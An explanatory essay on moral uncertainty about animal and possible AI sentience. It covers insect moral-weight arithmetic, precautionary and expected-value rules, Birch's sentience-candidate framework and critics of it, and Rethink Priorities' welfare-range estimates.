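# Moral Uncertainty About the Value of Non-Human Life, and Whether It Supports Extreme Conclusions

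## The argument from uncertain sentience to extreme conclusions

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters or what is right, rather than about the facts. For non-human life, it includes uncertainty about which beings count morally, how much they count, and which ethical theory is correct. Jeff Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022) describes the Western history of the subject as a gradual widening of the range of beings thought to matter. Many philosophers once believed that only rational agents matter morally, and many now base moral standing on the capacity for feeling instead.

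About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for each person. If each insect has any moral value, and if small amounts of value add up, then insects together may matter more than humanity. A few philosophers are prepared to accept this conclusion, while others take it as a sign that one of the premises is false.

### Sentience, moral patients, credence and weight

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Wild Animal Initiative's *Handling uncertainty about moral patienthood* (2019) points out that sentience does not require the ability to think about those experiences or report them. An animal could therefore be in pain without knowing it. Reacting sensibly to threats does not by itself make something sentient. A chess program weighs losing a bishop against gaining a stronger position, presumably without feeling anything.

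A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives a fingernail as an example of something that is not a moral patient, since nobody has to justify cutting it up and throwing it away. If a pig is a moral patient, harming it needs a justification because the pig itself matters. This leaves open the pig's moral weight, which is how much its interests count relative to a human's, all things considered.

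A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks bees are probably not sentient, but might be, could have a credence of 0.1 that they are. This differs from giving bees a tenth of a human's moral weight, which means thinking that bees do matter, but less than humans. The two figures are easy to confuse because calculations about insects multiply them together.

Whether a bee feels pain is a question of fact, but a hard one to answer because nobody can observe sentience directly. Researchers infer it from anatomy and behaviour. Hermit crabs, for instance, trade off the voltage of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes this as evidence that the crab represents the value of what it stands to lose. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) replies that a system,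 such as a chess program, can represent and weigh values without being conscious. According to WellBeing International, an animal-welfare organisation, most philosophers accept that all vertebrates are conscious, with some dissent about fish. There is much less agreement about invertebrates, and very few people think that plants are sentient.

How much a bee's pain counts is a moral question, and no experiment on bees could settle it alone. Immanuel Kant is the standard example. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* explains that Kant rejected the idea that animals are unconscious automata and accepted that they are sentient, but still denied them moral status. A bee's moral weight involves both empirical and moral uncertainty, because it depends on how much a bee can feel and on whether equal feelings count equally whoever has them.

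### What gives a life value

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, makes sentience the test of whether a being's interests count. If a being cannot suffer, he writes, there is "nothing to be taken into account" (quoted in *Not All Animals are Equal*, Against Professional Philosophy, 2025). If it can, its interests count according to their strength, regardless of whose they are. The view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, is called unitarianism. It does not make all deaths equally bad, since a person generally has an interest in continuing to live that many animals may lack.

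In *The Ethic of Reverence for Life*, Albert Schweitzer holds that life as such is sacred. An ethical person does not tear a leaf from a tree, and carries a stranded worm back to the grass, without asking how much the tree or the worm can feel. Schweitzer allows necessary harm, so a farmer may mow a thousand flowers for fodder but should not knock the head off one more for amusement. In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor (1981) developed a more systematic life-centred theory, with rules for the treatment of living things. Answering a critic in *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?* (1984), Taylor found no good reason to believe that humans have greater inherent worth than animals or plants. He had already rejected the charge that his outlook makes killing a wildflower as bad as killing a person.

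Kant thought that only rational agents have moral status. He wrote that everything else in nature has "only a relative value as means" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral Status of Animals*). In his view, a man who shoots a dog too old to work violates no duty to the dog, but he damages his own humanity and may become harder towards people.

Other philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. Shelly Kagan, a prominent defender of this view, argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that beings with more sophisticated minds count for more. The reason against killing might then be extremely strong for an adult human, weaker for a dog and very weak for a fish. A view that gives the same amount of welfare more weight in some beings than in others is hierarchical, and it directly contradicts unitarianism.

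| What gives a life value | Human | Pig | Bee | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Singer) | Counts | Counts, and equal suffering counts as much as a human's | Counts if it can suffer | Does not count |
| Being alive (Schweitzer, Taylor) | Counts | Counts | Counts, sentient or not | Counts |
| Rational agency (Kant) | Full status, though infants are a hard case | No status; people have duties regarding it but not to it | No status | No status |
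| Graded status (Kagan) | Highest of the four | Lower | Much lower, if it has any | None, if status depends on having a mind |

The bee's column shows why the factual and moral questions need separate treatment. A discovery about insect nerves could transform the bee's moral standing on Singer's view, but it would change nothing on Schweitzer's, which does not depend on feeling, or on Kant's, which requires more than feeling. These views can also be compatible. Sebo raises the possibility that we have one set of duties to rational beings, another to sentient beings and a third to living ones. Someone who cannot decide between the rows can divide their credence among them, which is how moral uncertainty enters the calculation.

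### From a millionth to ten trillion

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong set out the argument about insects in a review essay on three recent books, among them Birch's and Sebo's. They use two premises:

- The moral concern that people owe to an entity is proportional to its capacity for conscious states such as pain and pleasure.
- Insects, or at least many of them, have at least one millionth of the average human's capacity for such states.

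The ethical premise, or something close to it, is common among classical utilitarians, who judge acts by the total balance of pleasure over pain. The scientific premise is in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's judgement "not unreasonable". The millionth is a stipulated minimum and not a measurement; researchers who try to estimate how much different animals can feel have to work much harder for their figures. The rest is multiplication:

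10¹⁹ insects × 1/1,000,000 = 10¹³ human equivalents

That is ten trillion. With roughly eight billion people alive, insects outweigh humanity about 1,250 times over, and insect well-being "might then be our highest ethical priority".

Insects could carry great moral weight in total even if they are probably not sentient, because there are so many of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a political panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its population, its degree of sentience and the likelihood that it is sentient. If insects are 10 percent likely to have a millionth of human sentience, they get about a hundred seats for every seat humans get. Wild Animal Initiative had earlier argued, without doing the calculation, that even at 10 percent confidence in insect sentience, the number of insects may make their welfare worth working on.

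The expected moral weight of all insects is the number of insects, times the probability that they are sentient, times the weight of each one if it is. With eight billion humans and 10¹⁹ insects, humans outweigh insects only if the probability times the weight, measured relative to one human, is less than eight billion divided by 10¹⁹, which is below one in a billion. Someone who gives insect sentience only a one in a hundred chance would still have to put the weight of a sentient insect below about one twelve-millionth of a human's. Few people have opinions that precise about insects, and ordinary sceptics would not arrive at such low figures without deliberate effort.

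The same calculation applies to a single decision. In another of the essay's examples, a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill a neighbour. If each ant counts for a millionth of a human, the colony amounts to ten human equivalents, and the calculation favours saving the ants. If the probability that ants are sentient is only 10 percent, the colony's expected total falls to one human equivalent, and the two options tie. The result depends entirely on these figures, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use the case to show that the sentience of insects does not by itself imply that harming a million or a billion of them is worse than harming one human.

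Other premises lead to more extreme conclusions. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo takes seriously the possibility that all moral patients have an equal stake in life, so that the best possible ant life weighs as much as the best possible elephant life. If that is right, ants are moral patients, and their claims can be added together, then two ants on one trolley track outweigh a human stranger on the other. Sebo set out to defend including insects and future AI systems in the moral circle, but reports that he now feels "compelled to add microbes, current AI systems, and many other beings too" (quoted in the University of Technology Sydney's *Should we widen our moral circle?*, 2025).

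Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not endorse the conclusion about insects, although they think the work under review stops short of what its own principles imply. They jointly assert only that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far less priority than it usually receives. One of them is tempted to accept this consequence, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan rejects the principles without hesitation. He argues that if insect suffering mattered, driving a car or building a house would be monstrous. Since he finds that absurd, he concludes that animal suffering is not morally important.

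### The steps of the argument

The two premises leave much unstated, and the full argument has five steps. Its quantities are multiplied together, so the result is zero if any of them is zero, but a small value often still leaves a substantial result.

1. Insects have some probability of being sentient. The basic version takes their sentience for granted, and the version with the panel puts it at 10 percent.

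2. A sentient insect has some weight relative to a human. The argument uses a millionth, and by making concern strictly proportional to the capacity for feeling it turns a claim about insect minds into a claim about what people owe to insects.

3. The correct moral theory bases concern on sentience. On Kant's view the ten trillion human equivalents disappear, however much insects feel. A person who is unsure between theories may instead multiply by a credence. With a credence of 0.1 in the ethical premise and 0.1 in insect sentience, insects still come out about twelve times ahead of humanity. This calculation gives humans their full weight throughout and assumes that rival theories measure value on a common scale, which philosophers dispute.

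4. Small claims add up across individuals. Neither premise states this, yet without it there is no route from a millionth for one insect to ten trillion for all of them. Sebo's list of live possibilities does include it, in the form that ten lives are worth more than one.

5. People ought to act on expected value, that is, to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the act with the highest total. On this rule it is worth paying one unit to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing a thousand, because the expected loss is ten. In the case of insects, the rule treats a 10 percent chance that ten trillion human equivalents are at stake exactly like the certainty that one trillion are.

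## Rules for treating beings that may or may not be sentient

The calculation about insects multiplies their moral weight by the probability that they are sentient. Someone with exactly the same doubts about insects could handle those doubts differently. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three rules:

- The incautionary principle permits people to treat a being of uncertain sentience as if it were not sentient.
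- The precautionary principle requires them to treat it as if it were sentient.
- The expected value principle requires them to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

### A hundred crabs

Suppose a restaurant is about to boil 100 live crabs, and the chef has a credence of 0.2 that crabs are sentient. Let one unit of harm be what one sentient crab suffers when boiled. Boiling them all then does 100 units of harm if crabs are sentient and none if they are not. Stunning the crabs first would prevent the harm, at a cost to the restaurant equivalent to 10 units. If the chef has no stunner, the only way to prevent the harm is to take crab off the menu, at a cost equivalent to 50 units. These figures are made up, and putting a crab's pain and a restaurant's costs on one scale is contested.

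| Principle | Harm the chef must count | Stun the crabs for 10? | With no stunner, drop crab from the menu for 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | 0 | Optional | Optional |
| Precautionary | 100 | Required | Required |
| Expected value | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Required | Not required |

At a credence of 0.001, the expected harm falls to 0.1 units, so under the expected value principle even the stunner isn't worth its price. Under the precautionary principle, the chef still counts all 100 units. The incautionary principle permits boiling even at a credence of 0.9, because some doubt remains.

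The chef is unsure whether crabs in general can suffer, so either all hundred suffer or none does, and the average of 20 units never occurs. Someone who mainly wants to rule out the worst outcome will focus on the possible 100 units, while someone who hates wasted effort will focus on the 80 percent chance that the stunner prevents no suffering.

Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. He concludes that, on either principle, people ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status, and that morality is more demanding, and its requirements harder to know, than they might have thought. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that in *The Moral Circle* Sebo stays neutral between precaution and multiplying by the probability of sentience.

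The expected value principle and the precautionary principle give very different results for insects. At a credence of 0.1 that insects are sentient, the expected value principle reduces their ten trillion human equivalents to one trillion. The precautionary principle keeps all ten trillion, even at a credence of 0.0001. Precaution with no lower limit on probability therefore leads to more extreme conclusions than multiplying by the probability does, and it applies to bacteria as well as bees. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a one in a trillion chance of harm is no reason to assume the harm will happen. They add that some possible harms exclude each other, since a victim cannot both die now and feel pain later.

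A usable precautionary principle therefore needs a cut-off. Ignoring every probability below some number creates its own problems, and Birch bases the cut-off on the quality of the evidence instead.

### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, either on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Birch thinks people of almost any moral or religious outlook can accept this duty. A utilitarian, a Christian who believes in stewardship of the animals, and a Kantian who thinks cruelty damages one's own character would each give a different reason for it. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, such as torturing an animal for fun, or if the activity is defensible but people take too few precautions.

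To apply this duty where sentience is in doubt, Birch introduces the idea of a sentience candidate. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

1. The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting the being.
2. The evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

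Birch argues that anyone who puts a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without asking what precautions would be proportionate is reckless or negligent. Personal doubt is no excuse, so a cook who doubts that crabs feel anything still has to find out why scientists think they might. A being can count as a candidate without being more likely than not to be sentient, but there must be some positive evidence that it is. Failing to rule sentience out is not enough, because nobody can currently rule it out conclusively for anything.

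Some beings fall short of the standard but might meet it after more research, and human activity affects them in ways that could call for precautions. Birch calls these investigation priorities. The urgent task is to gather evidence about them, since precautions designed without it might do no good.

Birch proposes that scientists who disagree about which theory of consciousness is true could still agree on a range of theories to take seriously, an agreement he calls a meta-consensus. The range runs from theories on which sentience requires a part of the prefrontal cortex that is greatly expanded in primates to theories on which a midbrain, or anything that does its job, is enough. Invertebrates have neither a cortex nor a midbrain of the vertebrate kind, so the case for their sentience depends on theories that accept a functional substitute.

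### Which animals qualify, and why

| Birch's class | Animals | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience candidate | Adult vertebrates, including all fishes | Midbrain mechanisms that fishes share with mammals |
| Sentience candidate | Octopuses, squid, cuttlefish | Strong results on pain tests, especially in octopuses |
| Sentience candidate | Crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps | Trade-offs in hermit crabs; anxiety-like states in crayfish |
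| Sentience candidate | Adult insects | The central complex; learning and working memory in bees |
| Investigation priority | Penaeid shrimps | Very few studies; a shrunken brain centre for learning |
| Investigation priority | Insect larvae | A central complex that has not fully developed |
| Investigation priority | Spiders, snails, nematode worms | Suggestive behaviour, but too little of the right kind |
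| Neither | Plants, single-celled organisms | No brain or anything analogous |

Much of this rests on a review that Birch led for the British government in 2021. The team examined more than 300 studies of cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) and decapods (crabs, lobsters and shrimps), looking for eight signs of pain. They reported high confidence that octopuses show at least seven.

In one of the strongest experiments, Robyn Crook let pygmy octopuses choose between three chambers with different wall patterns, then injected some of them with acetic acid in a chamber they had liked. These octopuses came to avoid that chamber and to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. They also scraped at the skin where the acid had gone in until the anaesthetic took effect. If they had merely linked the wall pattern with the acid, the pattern alone should have set off the scraping.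 Instead their preferences changed, which suggests to Birch that something in the octopus evaluates places by what happened there.

The hermit crabs' trade-off between shock and shell matters for a similar reason. A crab can feel the shock directly, but not the value of the shell it would give up. Bumblebees make a comparable trade-off when they choose between heated feeders, accepting more heat for sweeter sugar water before they have touched either. The bee study has since drawn published criticism, and its team has replied.

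The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with fewer than four hundred neurons, shows how misleading such behaviour can be. It normally avoids a surface that would dry it out, but if it is hungry enough it will cross one to reach an attractive smell. This resembles the crab's trade-off, but in the worm, hunger most likely just dampens the neuron that detects the threat, through a single connection. Birch therefore does not count the worm's behaviour as a sign of sentience. He admits that much is unknown about how crabs and bees make their decisions, so they might turn out to use a mechanism almost as simple. Even if they don't, one can still object that weighing values is not evidence of sentience, because a chess program does it too.

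Insects long seemed poor candidates for sentience. Entomologists described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it, and a dragonfly that ate its own detached abdomen. Birch replies that clusters of nerves in the abdomen and thorax may handle injuries locally, while the brain still weighs risks and rewards in other situations. Insects do respond to intense heat, for example.

Birch's main argument for including insects is anatomical. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have argued that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, builds a model of the moving body in space. The vertebrate midbrain does the same, and on one theory that is enough for sentience. All adult insects have a central complex, and Birch accepts all fishes as candidates for sentience on similar grounds, so he thinks consistency requires accepting all adult insects too. Including them multiplies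 the number of candidate species by at least twenty and perhaps by more than a hundred. He calls their inclusion a judgement call on which other expert panels could easily differ.

The argument is only as strong as the midbrain theory. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that a more popular group of theories attributes consciousness to the connections between parts of a brain, regardless of which regions it contains. They also ask why Birch dismisses sentience in plants as speculative but not the midbrain theory, and they find it unclear whether his arguments meet a high enough standard. Birch could answer that the midbrain theory has experimental support in mammals, while the plant theory has none in any organism. That seems right, but this evidence supports only the possibility that insects are sentient. It doesn't measure the probability, so the 10 percent in the calculation about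 insects is not an empirical finding.

The classes also reflect how much research anyone has done. The whiteleg shrimp is the most commercially important farmed shrimp in the world, but scientists have barely studied its group for sentience, so it is only an investigation priority, even though it may be just as sentient as a crab. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* criticises Birch for picking out candidates mainly by signs of pain, when an animal might have other good and bad experiences. Birch largely agrees. He says the 2021 team kept the focus on pain partly because earlier law and research focused on it, and that they might have chosen differently if they had been starting afresh. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues defend the approach and propose improvements in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*.

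Veit (2026) argues in *Where Does Sentience Begin?* that it is a mistake to look for a sharp line between sentient and non-sentient animals. This objection applies less to Birch's lines than it may seem, because they divide animals by the state of the evidence, so new evidence can move an animal from one class to another without any change in the animal itself.

### Proportionality without a common scale

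Once people class crabs as sentience candidates, they still have to discuss which precautions would be proportionate. Birch proposes four tests for this. A precaution should be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how people handle other risks.

The kitchen with its hundred crabs shows how the discussion might go. Requiring a stunner violates nobody's basic rights, so it is permissible in principle. It is harder to say whether the requirement is adequate. A commercial stunner causes seizure-like nerve activity in lobsters and crayfish and leaves them unresponsive for ten minutes to an hour, but nobody knows whether they are unconscious. If an animal is boiled without stunning, its nervous system stays active for well over a minute, and sometimes for two and a half minutes. Birch would therefore have the cook stun the crab, then kill it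 quickly with a blade or spike before boiling it. The remaining tests are whether the cost to kitchens is justified and whether the rule is consistent with how people treat other animals they kill for food.

In Birch's approach, the strength of the evidence matters because weak evidence cannot justify drastic measures, but the chef's credence of 0.2 is not used as a multiplier. Birch denies that proportionality is simply a comparison of costs and benefits. He argues that there are many possible ways to convert a dog's or a crab's welfare into human terms and too little reason to prefer any of them.

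Birch would give the decision to citizens' panels of about 150 people, chosen at random to resemble the population. Experts would answer factual questions, such as how much a stunner reduces the risk of suffering, and the citizens would answer moral ones, such as how much risk is acceptable. Elected politicians would then adopt, amend or reject the recommendation. If a panel decided after due deliberation that people may do whatever they like to octopuses, he says he would accept the verdict for public policy, though not in his private life.

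This is how Birch avoids the conclusion that insects outweigh humanity, because without a common scale there is no total of ten trillion to act on. He expects that a panel would reject bans on driving or pesticides as not reasonably necessary, and in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026) he calls robust rights for individual insects untenable.

Cities kill enormous numbers of insects, but no ordinary panel would think it proportionate to raze London to save them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who are not satisfied with Birch's principles, ask why not. Birch describes who should decide and what they should discuss, but he doesn't explain why the panel would be right. Someone who already believes that insects outweigh people will see the panel's decision as nothing more than humans favoring their own species.

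### Whether overlooking sentience is the worse mistake

The case for leaning towards caution rests on what Birch calls an asymmetry of risk. He opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained to her why there were tubes in her body. When she could communicate again, she said she had tried to hold her breath "to get away from all the pain".

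Birch argues that people who deny the sentience of sentient beings tend to do them terrible harm, whereas treating non-sentient things as sentient may waste time and money but often does less serious damage that is easier to control. In the abstract of *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) adds that decision makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were overconfident that sentience was absent.

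A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *H* be the harm that follows if a being is sentient and nobody takes precautions, *C* the cost of the precautions, and *p* the probability of sentience. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, so precautions are worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *H*

A credence of 0.2 is enough to justify the stunner, where *C*/*H* is 10/100, but not taking crab off the menu, where it is 50/100. Overlooking sentience is indeed the worse mistake when precautions demand little and the possible suffering is severe, as with pain relief for an unresponsive patient, but this need not always be so. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make the same point about Birch's wording. If overlooking sentience is only "often" the worse mistake, then wrongly attributing sentience could often be worse too. If Birch means that overlooking it is generally worse, he has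 to know how frequent and how severe each mistake is, and that depends on the very science in dispute. Zuradzki likewise asks for a justification that takes more account of the differences between domains, and for a clearer distinction between kinds of risk aversion that lead to different policies.

A further difficulty arises when the number of animals is very large. On the earlier figures for insects and humanity, *C*/*H* is 0.0008, so anyone who thought insects more than 0.08 percent likely to be sentient would have to sacrifice humanity for them. Stated in numbers, then, the asymmetry argument can support extreme measures as well as moderate precautions, depending on the totals. Birch can avoid this only because he rejects the common scale, but then the asymmetry has to be clear from the individual case. It is clear for Bainbridge and reasonably clear for the stunner, but not at all clear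 when a colony of ten million ants is weighed against one neighbour.

### Caution about harm and caution about liberty

What counts as erring on the side of caution depends on which error one most wants to avoid. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong compare it to publishing in science. A cautious researcher who fears spreading falsehoods waits for strong evidence, while a cautious researcher who fears missing a danger, such as a possible toxin, reports weak evidence at once.

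If the worst error would be to hurt fish, caution favours banning painful fishing methods as soon as there is suggestive evidence of pain, but if it would be to take away people's livelihoods and freedom without good reason, caution favours allowing those methods until the evidence is strong. The second attitude has a respectable precedent in John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. He also worried about people who stretch the idea of harm. If Catholics could say that other forms of worship harm them, little religious freedom would survive. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read Mill as putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict liberty, and they see no reason why caution about possible animal suffering should always win.

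Birch (2017) was already responding to critics who made a similar objection, that precaution gives inconsistent advice. His 2024 book discusses a case with grave risks on both sides, the closing of British schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Closing them protected people at risk of severe illness, but Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that the truly precautionary policy was to keep them open, because closure put children at risk of lost learning, isolation and abuse. Birch advises looking first for a response proportionate to both risks. If there isn't one, somebody must make a value judgement about which risk is worse.

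That is a sensible answer, and it meets most of the critics' demands. Caution alone favours neither the crab nor the cook. A precaution such as stunning, which protects the animal and burdens people little, can satisfy both kinds of caution. But when the interests conflict, the choice depends on a value judgement.

### Who makes the moral judgements

Birch wants the public to make that judgement. He warns against what he calls the tyranny of expert values, again using the school closures as his example. In March 2020 epidemiologists told the government to close schools, which meant weighing harm to children against harm to clinically vulnerable people. They relied on their own values to do this, and no democratic process examined the result.

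In *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, published in *Animal Sentience*, West (2026) applies this standard to Birch's own framework and argues that the framework requires scientists, who are not accountable to the public, to make consequential moral judgements. For example, to identify sentience candidates, experts must decide whether a being's sentience is a possibility that "it would be irresponsible to ignore". That is partly a moral question, and they answer it before any panel meets. If they decide that spiders do not qualify, citizens may never discuss precautions for them.

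Birch concedes in the book that sentience candidature is unavoidably a mixed judgement, part science and part value. He offers some safeguards: open consultation on the options that a panel will consider, the chance for panel members to question the experts' wording, and provisional measures for investigation priorities as well as candidates. These reduce the damage from a bad classification, but experts still decide the classification. West proposes replacing the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert opinions that makes the value judgements in them visible and open to democratic oversight. Since Birch already accepts that experts make such judgements, he would lose little by adopting this method.

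Leaving more to citizens also has drawbacks. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that 150 people can deliberate together, or learn enough of a technical subject in the time they have, and they expect panels to favour tradition and human interests. Adenitire worries that a standard every reasonable outlook can accept may be set at the minimum they all support, and that this minimum will be even lower if Birch counts academic theories that deny animals any moral status among those outlooks.

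### When behaviour and anatomy both give out

For animals, Birch can combine several kinds of evidence. If an octopus guards a wound, avoids the place where it was injured and seeks out an anaesthetic, pain is a good explanation for the whole pattern. The octopus doesn't know that people are looking for signs of pain, but an AI system may have learned exactly which signs they look for. The large language models behind chatbots train on vast amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of feelings and of what makes such descriptions believable. A chatbot's convincing description of its misery is therefore no evidence that it is miserable. Birch calls this the gaming problem, and it can arise without any intention to deceive. For example, engineers at Imperial College London have built a robotic patient that grimaces under pressure so that doctors can practise on it, and a visitor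 who didn't know it was a robot might well be horrified.

Anatomy is not much help either, because a language model has no midbrain or anything built to resemble one. Birch suggests checking whether the model's internal workings include computations that some theories link to consciousness. According to one such theory, information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" broadcasts it to the rest of the system. If researchers found that a model had learned to do this, he would class it as a sentience candidate.

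McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, thinks we are too uncertain for precaution to work. A precautionary rule needs a probability threshold at which measures begin. Researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness count, how much each should count, and whether any of them apply to machines, so an estimate for a given AI system will have too wide a margin of error for anyone to say with confidence whether the system meets the threshold. In terms of the crab calculation, we may know *C* and *H* roughly, but we have no usable *p*.

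An alternative is to avoid creating any AI system whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland argues that this also fails, because people cannot agree on which systems those are. Some are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think the question is open.

McClelland's solution is to split sentience into two parts. A sentient being must be conscious, and it must have states with valence, meaning states that are good or bad to be in. Researchers can investigate the second part without settling the first. For example, sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they do not experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. Similarly, an AI system cannot be sentient unless it has states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious. McClelland proposes that developers avoid building systems with such states.

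This helps by shifting the uncertainty to a question that ordinary research might answer, but the research has a long way to go. Some language models will give up points in a game to avoid stipulated pain, much as hermit crabs will give up a shell to avoid a shock, but McClelland admits that the models may only have learned to respond as if they had valenced states. The proposal could also require people to give up the benefits of advanced AI if such AI turned out to need valenced states, though McClelland leaves it to critics to show that it does.

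He thinks avoidance is possible with AI but not with animals, since the animals already exist. That is true of wild insects, but farmed shrimps and insects exist only because people breed them, and anyone unsure whether they can suffer could decline to breed more.

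## How much an animal's experience might count

The calculation about insects stipulated that an insect's experience counts a millionth as much as a human's, but charities that help animals need estimates based on some evidence. For instance, they may have to decide whether docking pigs' tails is worse than trimming chickens' beaks, an example from *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*.

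Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and donors, made the most ambitious attempt to produce such estimates in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022. The project's median figure for a bee is 0.071 of a human, about 70,000 times the stipulated millionth. If that is even roughly right, the argument about insects is far stronger than the original version. Advocates have since used the figure to argue against eating honey.

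### What a welfare range is

The philosopher Bob Fischer, who led the project, compared individuals to buckets and welfare to water in an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Some buckets may hold more than others. A bucket's size represents an individual's capacity for welfare, which is its lifespan multiplied by its welfare range, the gap between the best and worst it can feel at one time. The project estimated only the welfare range because most practical choices concern how well animals live over a given period.

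The median welfare range for chickens is 0.332, which means that a chicken's best and worst experiences are about a third as intense as a human's, after a discount for the chance that chickens feel nothing. This doesn't make three chickens worth one person, because the value of a whole life also depends heavily on lifespan. An animal with half a human's welfare range that lives for 10 years, against a human's 80, has a sixteenth of a human's lifetime capacity for welfare.

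The human benchmark is the average welfare of an average person in full health, and the best and worst states are not the most extreme ones possible. Fischer says he has no idea how to compare a person's experience on the drug MDMA with a chicken's enjoyment of corn.

A welfare range can be used as a moral weight if we assume hedonism and unitarianism. Under hedonism, only the intensity of pleasure and pain matters, so the greater variety of human experience adds nothing by itself. Unitarianism rules out any further discount for species. Someone who rejects both can still treat a welfare range as a description of what an animal can feel. A Kantian, for example, could accept that a pig's pains are half as intense as a person's and still deny that pigs have moral status. Fischer, replying to Nick Laing's *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* (2025), said the Moral Weights Project was badly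 named because it doesn't give all-things-considered moral weights.

### Converting a hen's welfare into human terms

Health economists measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life, whether through early death or through illness that makes several years worse. Many charities compare their programmes by the number of DALYs they avert. Fischer's team wanted to put animals on the same scale.

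Suppose that a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and that both ranges extend equally far above and below zero. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50, a hen's runs from −5 to 5. Suppose also that a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as a hen can be, at −2.5, while a hen in a cage-free barn is only a quarter as badly off, at −1.25. Moving her out of the cage gains 1.25 points. Averting one DALY gives a person a year at 50 instead of 0, so the move is worth

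1.25 / 50 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year

Keeping forty hens out of cages for a year would then be worth as much as giving one person an extra year of full health. The figure of one tenth is only an illustration. With the project's median for chickens, 0.332, twelve hens would be enough.

Whether the welfare range is symmetric around zero matters here too. If a hen's welfare ran from −9 to 1, her range would still be a tenth of a human's, but the same move would gain 2.25 points and be worth 0.045 DALYs. The answer also depends on how bad cages are for hens, which a welfare range doesn't measure.

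### From ninety traits to one number

Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's feelings are, so the team started by asking what feelings are for. On three leading theories, pleasure and pain represent how good or bad something is for the animal, let it compare different options on a single scale, or help it learn. An animal that represents more, makes more complex choices or has a richer emotional life might therefore be capable of stronger feelings.

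This inference is open to doubt because, if pain exists to help animals learn, a poor learner might need more of it. Fischer himself mentions Richard Dawkins's suggestion that simple animals may need stronger pain signals than humans do, because they remember less about what to avoid.

Guided by these theories, Rethink Priorities listed more than 90 traits, including parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward. Specialists then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species, often spending two or three hours on one trait in one species. They graded the evidence from "likely no" to "likely yes", and wrote "unknown" where they found nothing relevant.

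The reviewers found it hard to grade species consistently. At first, they gave honeybees a "lean yes" and pigs a "lean no" for transitive inference, which is working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C. They had held the two species to different standards, so they raised the pigs' grade. The review found many unknowns, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits, and very few clear negatives, partly because positive results are easier to publish.

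Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned the grades into numbers. They simulated each species 10,000 times. In each run, a trait graded "likely yes" had a probability of between 0.75 and 1 of being present, while an unknown trait had a probability of zero. They then added up the traits, giving five times the weight to the ones they trusted most, and compared the total with the human total, assuming that humans have every trait.

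The team used eight models, weighted equally, to convert these totals into welfare ranges. The simplest divides the animal's total by the human one. Another cubes both totals first, which makes the gaps between species much wider. A third divides the traits connected with feeling by those connected with thinking, so an animal with few thinking traits can score above a human. The published figures also include a ninth model, based on the number of neurons.

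Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, and they may fit more experience into each second. The team put the chance that this matters for welfare at 28 percent and raised or lowered each range accordingly. Finally, they multiplied each range by the probability that the species is capable of sentience.

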